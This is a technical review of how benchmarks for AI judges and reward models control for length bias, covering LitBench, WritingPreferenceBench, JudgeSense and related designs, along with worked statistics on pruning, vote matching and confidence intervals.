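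### Keeping lengths within a factor of two

Other researchers limit the length difference within each pair. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 test pairs for six biases in judges, including length bias and concreteness bias, a preference for answers with details such as figures, citations and technical terms. These details add length, so a judge that favours long answers may appear to favour concrete ones. To separate the two biases, the researchers hand-edited the pairs for the five biases other than length bias until neither answer was more than twice as long as the other.

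Park and colleagues chose this limit after testing a single evaluator, a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained on 268,000 human preferences. The test pairs came from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction better than the other. They grouped the pairs by the length of the worse answer divided by that of the better one. The evaluator's accuracy fell once this ratio passed 2.

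Length may not be the only reason for the fall. LLMBar combines ordinary pairs with adversarial ones, in which the worse answer often looks better on the surface. The evaluator was right on 81.5% of the ordinary pairs, but on only 57.6% to 73.4% of those in the four adversarial groups. If the worse answer is long more often in adversarial pairs, some of the fall comes from whatever else makes those pairs difficult. Lengthening the same answers step by step would have been a better test.

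A factor-of-two limit also allows a 300-word answer to be paired with a 590-word one, and the longer answer could be the worse one in every pair. A judge with a bias toward longer answers could then fail the test for concreteness bias even if it has no concreteness bias.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reused the limit in a larger benchmark covering 12 biases. They took pairs that people had already ranked and usually rewrote them so that the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as a reference to an authority. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

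For biases other than length, the researchers kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. They describe no limit on how much longer the better answer could be. If it is five times as long as the worse one, a judge with length bias is likely to keep choosing it whatever the researchers add to the worse one. The test could then understate the bias being tested. The researchers also applied the limit before rewriting the answers, so some of the final pairs may exceed it.

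A threshold from one evaluator probably doesn't apply to others. When Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer wordier and the better one terser, 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Results also differed between two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model Park and colleagues used. One lost 15.5% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 38.2%.

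These figures show how often judges failed, but not the length ratio at which each judge began to fail. Still, the most sensitive judges could well be affected at ratios far below 2, while the limit may be stricter than necessary for the others. A designer using a ratio limit should test several judges on answers like those in the benchmark and set the limit for the most sensitive one.

### A limit of three tokens

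Wu and colleagues rechecked one of their results with a much tighter limit. They had trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, and wanted to know whether this led to better answers. A chat model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and Llama-3-70B compared the answer that the new reward model scored highest with the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. The researchers also trained the chat model on the selected answers. The new reward model won up to 59% of the comparisons.

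Language models often favour longer answers, so the new reward model might have won simply by selecting those. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens, excluding identical answers. The new reward model won 58% of these comparisons on RewardBench prompts and 57% on prompts from UltraFeedback, another dataset. When they trained the chat model on the selected answers, the win rate was 52%.

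Each setting had about 3,000 prompts, but only 100 to 250 pairs met the limit. By the significance formula in the previous section, a win rate is significant above 58.2% with 100 pairs and above 55.2% with 250. The results of 58% and 57% would be significant with 250 pairs but not with 100, and 52% would not be significant with either. The recheck is fairly weak evidence that length doesn't explain the whole advantage.

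The remaining pairs are probably not typical either. Two short answers are more likely to be within 3 tokens of each other than two long ones, so the recheck may provide little evidence about long answers. The limit is also less strict for short answers, because 3 tokens is a large difference when an answer has only 10.

If a similar proportion of JudgeBench's 350 pairs met the same limit, only 12 to 29 would remain. It would be more practical to keep all the pairs and report a separate score for those in which the longer answer is wrong.

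## Two controls for creative writing: LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench

JudgeBench needs questions with known solutions, so its method doesn't work for stories, poems or speeches. Gold labels for creative writing have to come from readers, who may simply prefer longer texts. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) balanced the pairs so that the better story is the longer one in half of them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tried to match the two texts in each pair for length. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, also leaves out texts with serious grammar or factual errors.

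### Reddit stories paired by upvotes

LitBench takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories for a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The test stories date from 2023 or later and the training stories from before 2023. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.

In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as better, as long as the other has at least 25% fewer. Older stories have had more time to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the better story was also newer.

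Some of these labels are probably noisy. The closest pairs that pass the filter have about 14 upvotes to 10. If 24 readers each upvoted one of two equally good stories at random, a split of 14 to 10 or wider would occur 54% of the time. Fein and colleagues point out that people upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 pairs themselves, the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, and many of the losing ones were dry or confusing. Grammar mistakes rarely separated them.

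### Pruning the length differences

In 65.25% of the pairs that met these conditions, the better story was the longer one. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 bins by length difference and removed pairs until, for any given difference, the better story was the longer one about as often as the shorter one. This left 2,480 test pairs, made from 3,543 stories with an average length of 550 words.

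Symmetric pruning also defeats rules that use the size of the gap, which balancing the direction alone does not. Singhal and colleagues had pruned their training data in much the same way.

The method discards many pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs with a winner-longer share of 65.25%, the longer story is better in 6,525 and the shorter one in 3,475. For each size of gap, pruning can keep only as many pairs of one kind as there are of the other, so

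pairs kept = 2 × Σ min(Lᵢ, Sᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the number of pairs with gap size i in which the longer story is better, and Sᵢ is the number in which the shorter one is. If the longer story wins more often at every gap size, 2 × 3,475 = 6,950 pairs survive. That is the maximum. Fewer survive if the shorter story wins more often at some gap sizes, as in this example with only two:

| Length gap | Longer story better | Shorter story better | Pairs kept |
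|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 | 2,475 | 4,000 |
| Large | 4,525 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,525 | 3,475 | 6,000 |

If readers preferred the longer story in 65.25% of LitBench's original test pairs, the researchers must have started with at least 3,569 pairs to end up with 2,480. That minimum assumes that readers preferred the longer story in every discarded pair. The remaining pairs may be harder or easier than the original ones.

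Symmetric pruning also leaves one kind of length cue in place, because it balances only the difference between the two lengths. Suppose readers like stories of about 600 words, so they prefer a 400-word story to a 200-word one and an 800-word story to a 1,000-word one. If the set has as many pairs of one kind as the other, the differences are symmetric, but a rule that picks the story closer to 600 words is right every time. A designer could check for this by training a simple classifier on the two lengths, as Namjoo and colleagues did with six features of the TruthfulQA options.

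### Training with and without the length filter

Fein and colleagues prepared 43,827 training pairs with the same filters and pruning. To see whether these steps helped, they trained small Llama-3.2-1B reward models on less carefully filtered versions of the data and tested them on the balanced test set.

A model trained on a version with 395,000 pairs, controlled for neither posting time nor length, levelled off at 65% accuracy. A model trained on a version with 1.03 million pairs, controlled for posting time but not length, levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Both were less accurate than the model trained on the fully filtered set, which is less than a twentieth the size of the larger set. The larger set also seems to have included stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so the length filter may not explain the whole difference.

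An overall accuracy of 70% on a balanced test can result from very different accuracies on its two halves. If the model picked the longer story in 75% of the pairs, for instance, it was right on 95% of the pairs where the longer story was better and 45% of those where the shorter one was. If the longer story had been better in 65.25% of the pairs, as in the original data, the same model would have scored 77.6%, about the same as the best model that Fein and colleagues trained on the pruned data.

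The best model, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 78% in 2025. A generative reward model, which writes out its verdict as text instead of giving each story a score, did almost as well. The best judge without special training was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored about 70%. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored just under 60%.

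The trained models may lead by five points because they picked up what the forum's readers like, rather than because they are better judges of fiction. They had learned from tens of thousands of votes on the same forum, while the untrained judges had only a prompt. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts, some of which asked which story would get more upvotes rather than which was better.

More recent scores are lower. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six public reward models on LitBench and got scores between 57.4% and 69.8%. Their own best model scored 69.6% after training on a mixture that included LitBench's training pairs and mathematics, code and safety data. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

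### How closely WritingPreferenceBench matches length

WritingPreferenceBench uses texts written by language models instead of people. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks for 51 kinds of writing, from poems to marketing emails, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full instructions. Twenty language models then wrote five answers to each task. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammar errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the task.

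Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining answers from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit for publication). A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding factors, "such as significant length disparities". The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

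Ying and colleagues call these pairs "length-matched", but they give no numerical limit for a significant disparity. Zhou and colleagues at least state theirs, a ratio of 2. The published length statistics show that the matching was loose:

| | Better answers | Worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mean words | 1,450 | 840 | 73% |
| English, median words | 962 | 792 | 21% |
| Chinese, mean words | 1,874 | 1,458 | 28% |
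| Chinese, median words | 1,341 | 1,219 | 10% |

The averages are much further apart than JudgeBench's, which differ by 0.2%, although JudgeBench made no attempt to match individual pairs.

The same statistics set a minimum for any limit that Ying and colleagues could have used. If no better answer were more than twice as long as the worse one, the root mean square of the better answers' lengths couldn't be more than twice that of the worse ones either. The root mean square can be calculated from the mean and the standard deviation:

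root mean square = √(mean² + standard deviation²).

For the English pairs, the standard deviations are 1,802 words for the better answers and 593 for the worse ones. Combined with the means, these give root mean squares of about 2,313 and 1,028 words, a ratio of 2.25. If the statistics count every pair once, at least one better answer must be 2.25 or more times as long as the worse answer in its pair. Even a generous limit, allowing one answer to be up to twice as long as the other, would have excluded that pair.

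Ying and colleagues attribute the wide spread of lengths among the better answers to the nature of creative work, arguing that good writing varies in length while mediocre writing follows formulas. They may be right, but the spread also creates a length cue, because an unusually long answer is more likely to be the better one. They don't report how often the better answer is the longer one, so it is unclear how much a judge could gain from this cue. The median lengths are closer together than the means, so a minority of very long answers may account for most of the difference in means.

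### Scores on WritingPreferenceBench

Ying and colleagues tested 21 judges of three types in 2025. The averages below are unweighted means of their scores.

| Type of judge | Judges | English average | Chinese average | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give a numerical score | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 46.8%, 62.6% |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 50.3%, 81.8% |
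| Language models with a prompt | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 42.0%, 68.7% |

WritingPreferenceBench reports in its summary that generative reward models are 81.8% accurate and ordinary ones 52.7%. But 81.8% is the score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The average over all three generative models and both languages is about 65%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. The results for ordinary reward models also probably contain an error, since two unrelated models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres.

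The evidence that judging creative writing requires explicit reasoning is weak. Another 7-billion-parameter model from the same RM-R1 series scored only 56.8% in English. On LitBench, reasoning before the verdict lowered the accuracy of generative reward models to 72%.

Prompted language models average close to 50%, but many individual models are clearly better than chance. By the significance formula used earlier for word counts, a score on 1,200 pairs is significantly better than chance if it exceeds 52.4%. Nine of the 14 language models exceeded that in English, led by Doubao-1.5-Pro with 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.7%.

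The differences between genres are less certain. Ying and colleagues stress that AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got 2 of them right. A judge guessing at random would get 2 or fewer, or 9 or more, right about once in 15 attempts.

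### The same pairs in both orders

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduced LongJudgeBench, a collection of tests that includes 263 of these pairs under the name WP-Bench. Judges see each pair in both orders, and their score is the average of the two results. With a plain prompt, eight judges scored between 51.1% and 63.9%. Explicit criteria noticeably helped only GPT-5.2, which rose from 52.7% to 57.2%.

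A judge can score near 50% because it keeps changing its mind or because it consistently disagrees with the annotators. The share of contradictory verdicts makes it possible to separate the two. Pairs with contradictory verdicts contribute an accuracy of 50%. If i is their share, and leaving ties aside, the accuracy on the other pairs is

(overall accuracy − i/2) / (1 − i).

Applying this to the results in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* gives the last column below.

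| Judge | Accuracy | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall scores for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often chose by position, but it agreed with the annotators on 72% of the pairs where it was consistent, which are probably the easier ones. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict, but it agreed with the annotators on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. It seems to have stable preferences that differ from the annotators'.

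LongJudgeBench also groups the pairs by the average length of the two answers. Judges were no less accurate on the longer pairs, and some were more accurate. This is weak evidence about length bias, which concerns the difference in length between the two answers rather than their average length.

### How each control treats a biased judge

The formula for shortcut accuracy in the first section assumes that a judge uses length only when it doesn't recognise the better answer. But length can also override a judge's assessment of the content. For example, a biased judge might be right on 80% of pairs if it considered only content, but pick the longer answer regardless of content in 40% of the pairs whose lengths visibly differ. We can compare it with an unbiased judge that ignores length and is right on 75% of pairs.

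| Pairs | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better in 65.25% | 75% | 74.1% |
| Balanced direction | 75% | 68% |
| Near-equal length | 75% | 80% |
| Longer answer always worse | 75% | 48% |

With balanced direction, the biased judge scores 12 points below its accuracy from content alone, so the unbiased judge scores higher. When lengths are nearly equal, the bias has no effect and the biased judge scores higher. That result correctly measures how well it judges content. But someone who chose the biased judge for this reason and then used it to rank chat models would be badly misled if one of the models padded its weaker answers, as in the last row.

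With balanced direction, following length lowers a judge's accuracy by b(a − 0.5), where a is its accuracy from content and b is the share of pairs in which length decides. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the penalty is the 12 points in the example. If a = 0.55 and b is the same, the penalty is only 2 points, because a judge that can hardly tell good writing from bad loses little by following length. The overall score on a balanced set is therefore a poor test for length bias where judges are weak, as in creative writing.

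Scoring the two halves of the set separately solves this problem. The judge with a = 0.55 scores 73% where the longer answer is better and 33% where it is worse. The 40-point gap equals b, however accurately the judge assesses content. Pairs of near-equal length can't be used to measure this gap, so a benchmark that uses them needs an additional test for length bias.

WritingPreferenceBench doesn't fully fit either design. Its answers often differ enough in length for a length bias to matter. The better answers are longer on average, so a judge that favours length may even score higher because of it.

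### Why the scores are close to chance

Ying and colleagues argue that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. These models score 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench but 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, where grammar, facts and length no longer indicate which answer is preferred. The comparison is weak because the two benchmarks differ in almost everything else, including the tasks, the models that wrote the answers and the source of the labels. A better test would compare a judge's accuracy on the same tasks before and after the filtering that removes these cues.

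LitBench provides some evidence against the length part of this explanation. Its pruning removes the advantage of picking the longer story, yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on it and only 49.3% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench. For o4-mini, the scores were 70% and 56.6%. These judges can clearly do better than guessing without the length cue, and grammar mistakes can't have helped them much on LitBench either.

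Noisy labels don't explain the low scores well. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with a true accuracy of a scores

0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

Random label errors pull every score towards 50%. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, even a perfect judge can score only 1 − e. Since RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English, at most about 18% of the English labels can be random errors, give or take sampling error. At that error rate, the language models' average of 55.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of just under 59%, which is still low. The annotators also saw clear differences between the English answers, rating the better ones 2.9 on average and the worse ones 1.6.

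Random errors also can't explain o3's score of 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, since a judge that guessed would score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. Unless many of its replies contained no usable verdict, o3 must have preferred something that the annotators disliked. This could be formatting. The annotators' guidelines give a low score to writing that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, while a model may reward the same feature as good organisation. In that case the benchmark still contains a surface cue, but the cue favours the worse answer.

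It may also matter that language models wrote all the answers. In a separate study, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst from each set. Human readers preferred the best-ranked story 57% of the time and the worst-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on stories by people, did no better than chance on these. Stories by the same few models are probably more alike than stories by different people, which would make them harder for any judge to tell apart.

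Finally, the filters may have removed differences in quality that are easy to see. Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs, one answer has obvious errors, and a judge is right on 95% of those pairs and 55% of the rest. It scores 71% on the whole set and 55% after the filter. This drop doesn't come from removing a shortcut, because recognising a badly written answer is part of judging writing. Removing such pairs makes sense for Ying and colleagues, who wanted to isolate creativity and style. But the filtered score underestimates how useful the judge would be on ordinary drafts, some of which contain errors.

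The same objection applies to length. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has noticeably more short texts among its rejected answers than among its chosen ones. The paper argues that this needn't be a verbosity bias, since detail matters in long texts and longer answers often contain more useful information. That is plausible, but the benchmark's data can't show whether it is true. Most of the gold labels come from a language-model judge, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* points out, so they may reflect that judge's preference for length. The chosen answers also come largely from bigger commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, and the two groups of models may differ in quality and in length for unrelated reasons.

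Designers could avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting results separately for the pairs they filter out. If a judge did well on pairs with a large length difference only when the longer answer was better, that would indicate length bias. If it did well in both directions, the filter had probably removed real differences in quality.

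## Exact balance and a new confound: JudgeSense

When designers remove pairs to balance length, the remaining pairs may differ in some other way. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) balanced length exactly, then found that their method had made one group of pairs harder than the other.

JudgeSense mainly tests whether a judge's verdict depends on the wording of the request. The judge sees each item in two wordings, more than once in each. JudgeSense compares how often the verdicts agree across wordings with how often they agree when the wording stays the same. The current version has 880 items and results for 25 judges. It replaces a version dated May 2026, whose data the researchers have withdrawn.

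Two of the four tasks use pairs. The preference task has 130 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, and the gold label is the majority vote of human annotators. The relevance task has 250 pairs of passages, and the judge picks the one more relevant to a search query about Covid-19. Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points on preference and 3.4 on relevance. The largest effect, 18.1 points, was on a task without pairs, in which judges rate a text's coherence from 1 to 5.

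This measure of consistency doesn't use the gold labels, so balancing can't stop a biased judge from scoring well. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in every wording and gets a perfect score. The researchers also check that no judge always gives the same reply, but this judge would pass because it answers "A" half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. The balance matters when someone uses the gold labels, for instance to measure accuracy or test for length bias.

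### Equal groups of unequal difficulty

In the source data for the preference task, annotators favoured the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the winner-longer share to exactly 50% by including equal numbers of pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one. Because the shorter answer won less often, they cut only pairs won by the longer one, from 167 to 65 in the current version.

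Because so many pairs have to be removed, the choice of which ones to remove matters. In an earlier build, the researchers chose them by vote margin. The two resulting groups were equal in size, but only 16% of the pairs in one had a unanimous vote, compared with 54% in the other. The average vote margin, as a share of the votes cast, was 0.567 in the first group and 0.745 in the second. The group with the closer votes was presumably the one where the longer answer is better, since the researchers had cut pairs from that group.

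Judges tend to do worse when two answers are close in quality. One likely reason is that answer order influences judges more in these cases. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a study of 15 judges, found that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on length. If one group has more close calls, a judge's accuracy will differ between the groups even if the judge ignores length.

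The table below compares three imaginary judges on the earlier build. The first ignores length and is right on 90% of unanimous pairs and 60% of contested pairs, where at least one annotator disagreed. The second also ignores length and is right on 75% of both. The third is like the first, except that in 10% of pairs it picks the longer answer regardless of content. The last column gives the difference when both groups have the same share of unanimous pairs.

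| Judge | Accuracy where the longer answer is better | Accuracy where the shorter answer is better | Difference | Difference with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length, weaker on close calls | 64.8% | 76.2% | −11.4 points | 0 |
| Ignores length, equally good on both | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows length in 10% of pairs, weaker on close calls | 68.3% | 68.6% | −0.3 points | +10.0 points |

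The first judge ignores length but seems to prefer short answers. The second seems to favor long answers more than the first does, but only because it is better at close calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn about this error. The third judge is biased, but the difference in difficulty hides almost all of it.

For a judge that ignores length, the false difference is

(u₁ − u₂)(c − d),

where u₁ and u₂ are the shares of unanimous pairs in the longer-better and shorter-better groups, c is the judge's accuracy on unanimous pairs and d its accuracy on contested ones. For the first judge this gives (0.16 − 0.54)(0.9 − 0.6) = −0.114. The difference disappears if the groups have the same share of unanimous pairs, or if the judge finds both kinds equally hard.

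The earlier build also left a length shortcut in place. Since the groups were the same size, the longer answer was better in 84 of every 130 contested pairs (65%) but only 16 of every 70 unanimous pairs (23%), which made exactly 50% overall. But a judge is most likely to fall back on length when the better answer is hard to identify, as in the contested pairs, where the longer answer was usually better.

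A judge that recognised the better answer in every unanimous pair and picked the longer answer in all the others would have scored 77%. If the unanimous pairs had been split evenly between those the longer answer won and those the shorter answer won, the same judge would have scored 67.5%. Having the longer answer win 50% of all pairs doesn't ensure that it wins 50% of the pairs where a judge can't recognise the better answer.

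### Matching the votes

Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed the problem by stratifying. They sorted the pairs into classes by the winner's lead in votes and the total number of votes, then chose from each class separately. In each class, they counted the pairs in which the shorter answer is better and chose the same number from the other group.

The longer answer is better in 24 of the 34 pairs in the example below, close to the 70% in the source data.

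| Vote | Shorter answer better | Longer answer better, before cutting | Keeping the closest votes | Matching the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 to 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Share unanimous | 60% | 58% | 0% | 60% |

Both numbers are necessary. Votes of 2 to 0 and 3 to 1 have the same lead, but only the first is unanimous.

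In the current version, each group has 65 pairs, of which 49 are unanimous, so the longer answer is better in half of the unanimous pairs and half of the contested ones. The groups' average vote margins are 0.8603 and 0.8605, and their medians are identical. Scores from the old and current versions aren't comparable, because the current one has a much larger share of unanimous pairs. The first judge in the earlier table would score 70.5% on the old version and 82.6% on the current one.

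Pairs with equal votes can still differ in difficulty. If annotators favor length itself, a shorter answer has to be clearly better to win 3 to 0, while a longer one can win 3 to 0 with a smaller advantage in quality. The pairs in which the shorter answer is better would then be easier for a judge that ignores length. The votes can't show this, because they already reflect the annotators' preference for length.

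The researchers also balanced only the direction of the length difference, whereas LitBench balances each size of gap. Matching both votes and gap sizes would be difficult with so few pairs. Four kinds of vote and five sizes of gap make 20 classes, so a group of 65 pairs would have about three in each.

### Faults in earlier builds

In the withdrawn version, answer A was originally the better answer in every preference and relevance pair. Twelve of the 13 judges chose A every time, which could have reflected either perfect judgment or a tendency to choose A regardless of content. The researchers then swapped the answers in 62 of the 125 preference pairs and 63 of the 125 relevance pairs. They reported that 11 judges still always chose A, and attributed this to position bias.

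That explanation now looks doubtful. Seven of the original 12 judges are also in the current version, which shows every pair in both orders, and none of them comes close to giving the same reply every time. Magistral Small gave the least varied replies to the preference pairs, and even those were about as varied as a 70/30 split between A and B. The earlier result probably came from some other fault in the first version.

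That version had another fault. One wording of the true-or-false task asked whether an answer contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other wordings. Judges that understood both questions seemed to contradict themselves, at nearly the same rate for every model tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that a rate that doesn't vary with the model is a property of the benchmark. The same reasoning should have made them suspicious when 12 different judges all gave the same reply to every pair.

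While rebuilding the benchmark, they found that the choice of wordings gave away the correct label. Each task has five wordings, which make ten possible pairs, and the program assigned these pairs to the items in rotation. It also produced correct and incorrect answers alternately. Because ten is an even number, each pair of wordings always came with the same label. Listing the ten pairs in order shows what happened:

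| Label | Pairs of wordings that always came with it |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 5 |
| Incorrect | 1 and 3, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 4, 4 and 5 |

The two wordings together determined the label. Wording 2 also came with a correct answer in three of its four pairs, and wording 4 in one of its four. This reproduces the 75/25 split that the researchers report for two of the wordings. A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right 75% of the time with wording 2 and 25% of the time with wording 4, and would have looked very sensitive to wording.

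A judge sees only one wording at a time, so it couldn't have used the full answer key. The analysis was at greater risk because the effect of a wording was mixed up with the effect of the label. The current version assigns the pairs of wordings at random, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

Some gold labels also contradicted each other, because the same answers appeared in more than one comparison. If answer X is labeled better than answer Y in one item and worse in another, a consistent judge can be right on only one of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that a judge that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong on nearly half the preference items. They now remove items until no conflicts remain.

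The order in which they consider the items affects the result. Starting with the clearest majorities would have left 106 items, of which 90.6% were unanimous and about 10 were contested. Starting with the most contested items left 130, of which 75.4% were unanimous and 32 were contested. They chose the second order because a set on which annotators nearly always agree can't separate a good judge from a mediocre one. But when two labels conflict, the one with the clearer majority is more likely to be right, so this order probably keeps more wrong labels.

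The last fault was in the relevance task. JudgeSense originally used wrong passages that shared as many words as possible with the query, so that judges couldn't succeed by matching words. But these passages contained more of the query's words than the right ones did, so picking the passage with fewer shared words was correct far more often than chance. JudgeSense now uses wrong passages with about the same retrieval score (a search program's estimate of how well a passage fits the query) as the right one.

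### What simple rules score

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that designers publish the scores of rules that involve no understanding before they publish any model's score. They did this for the finished files:

| Rule | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose answer A | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the longer text | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Choose the passage that shares more words with the query | 54.0% | – |

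The first row is exactly 50% because every pair appears in both orders. The length-only rule does not score exactly 50% on preference because the calculation leaves out ties. The calculation covers 256 of the 260 rows in the file, which is consistent with 65 pairs where the longer answer is better, 63 where the shorter one is better, and two ties.

The result for the word-overlap rule is the least certain. The rule can choose in only 252 of the 500 relevance rows, because the two passages tie in the others. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 47.8% to 60.0%, which includes chance, but that interval assumes the rows are independent. Each pair of passages appears in both orders, and the rule picks the same passage each time. The 252 rows are therefore only 126 independent observations, and the interval should run from about 45% to 62%.

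Even at the upper end of that wider interval, word overlap would give a judge only a small advantage. A judge that used it where possible and guessed on the remaining pairs would then score about 56% on the whole relevance task, compared with 52% at the measured 54.0%.

A designer should look for scores far below 50% as well as far above it. The overlap rule would have scored poorly on the old relevance pairs, which might have looked reassuring, but the reverse rule would have scored well.

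These three rules wouldn't have exposed the problem with vote margins, because the length-only rule also scores 50% when the contested pairs are all in one group. A designer could find it by running the length-only rule separately on unanimous and contested pairs. On the earlier build, the rule would have scored 23% on unanimous pairs and 65% on contested ones.

As with TruthfulQA, such checks find only the cues that someone thinks to test. But they take little compute, since they require no model, and anyone can repeat them on the released files.

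### The cost in pairs

The researchers had planned a round 250 preference items. Their counts imply that they started with 907 comparisons.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No sufficiently clear majority | 607 | 300 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 299 |
| Conflicting gold labels | 67 | 232 |
| Length balance | 102 | 130 |

Most of the losses came from unclear votes, but the length balance still removed 44% of the pairs that had passed every other check.

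With 130 pairs, scores are imprecise. If a judge is right on 75% of them, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 130) = 0.038.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 67.6% to 82.4%. With the 232 pairs available before the length balance, the margin would have been 5.6 points instead of 7.4. The 260 rows show each pair in both orders, so counting them as separate observations would make the margin too small, at 5.3 points.

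The 130 pairs also come from only 68 questions. If a judge got either all or none of the pairs from each question right, the margin of error would be more than 10 points. The real loss of precision is probably much smaller. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated their consistency results by question, the intervals hardly changed, though this may not hold for accuracy.

Small sets also make it hard to rank judges. Suppose two judges disagree on 20 of the 130 pairs. One of them must be right on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. That is a lead of 10 pairs, or 7.7 percentage points.

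Measuring length bias is harder still, because it requires comparing two groups of 65. If a judge is right on about 75% of each group, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The earlier build could produce an 11-point difference, which would be too small to detect in a single judge. It would still distort an average over many judges, because the same fault would affect all of them.

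Designers can cancel the advantage of the length-only rule without removing any pairs by calculating accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer answer is better and pairs in which the shorter one is, then averaging the two. The length-only rule scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its average is 50% whatever the size of the groups. For a judge with 75% accuracy on all 232 pairs, the margin of error would be 6.2 points, compared with 7.4 if pairs were removed to make the groups equal.

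The two groups would still need similar votes. A designer could achieve this by weighting some pairs more than others, but would lose some of that precision. The practical advantage of removing pairs is that anyone who calculates ordinary accuracy from the released file gets a balanced score, even if they don't know that the original votes favoured longer answers.

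## Adjusting the score or matching the reference: AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca

LitBench and JudgeSense could balance their pairs because gold labels showed which answer was better. AlpacaEval compares each chat model's answers with those of a fixed reference model and has no gold labels, so nobody can count how often the longer answer is better. Researchers have instead tried correcting the win rate for length differences, or comparing each answer with a reference of similar length.

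### A win rate that rises with length

AlpacaEval uses instructions chosen to resemble what people asked Alpaca, an early chat model. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the reference answers and is also the default judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the reference model scores 50% against itself.

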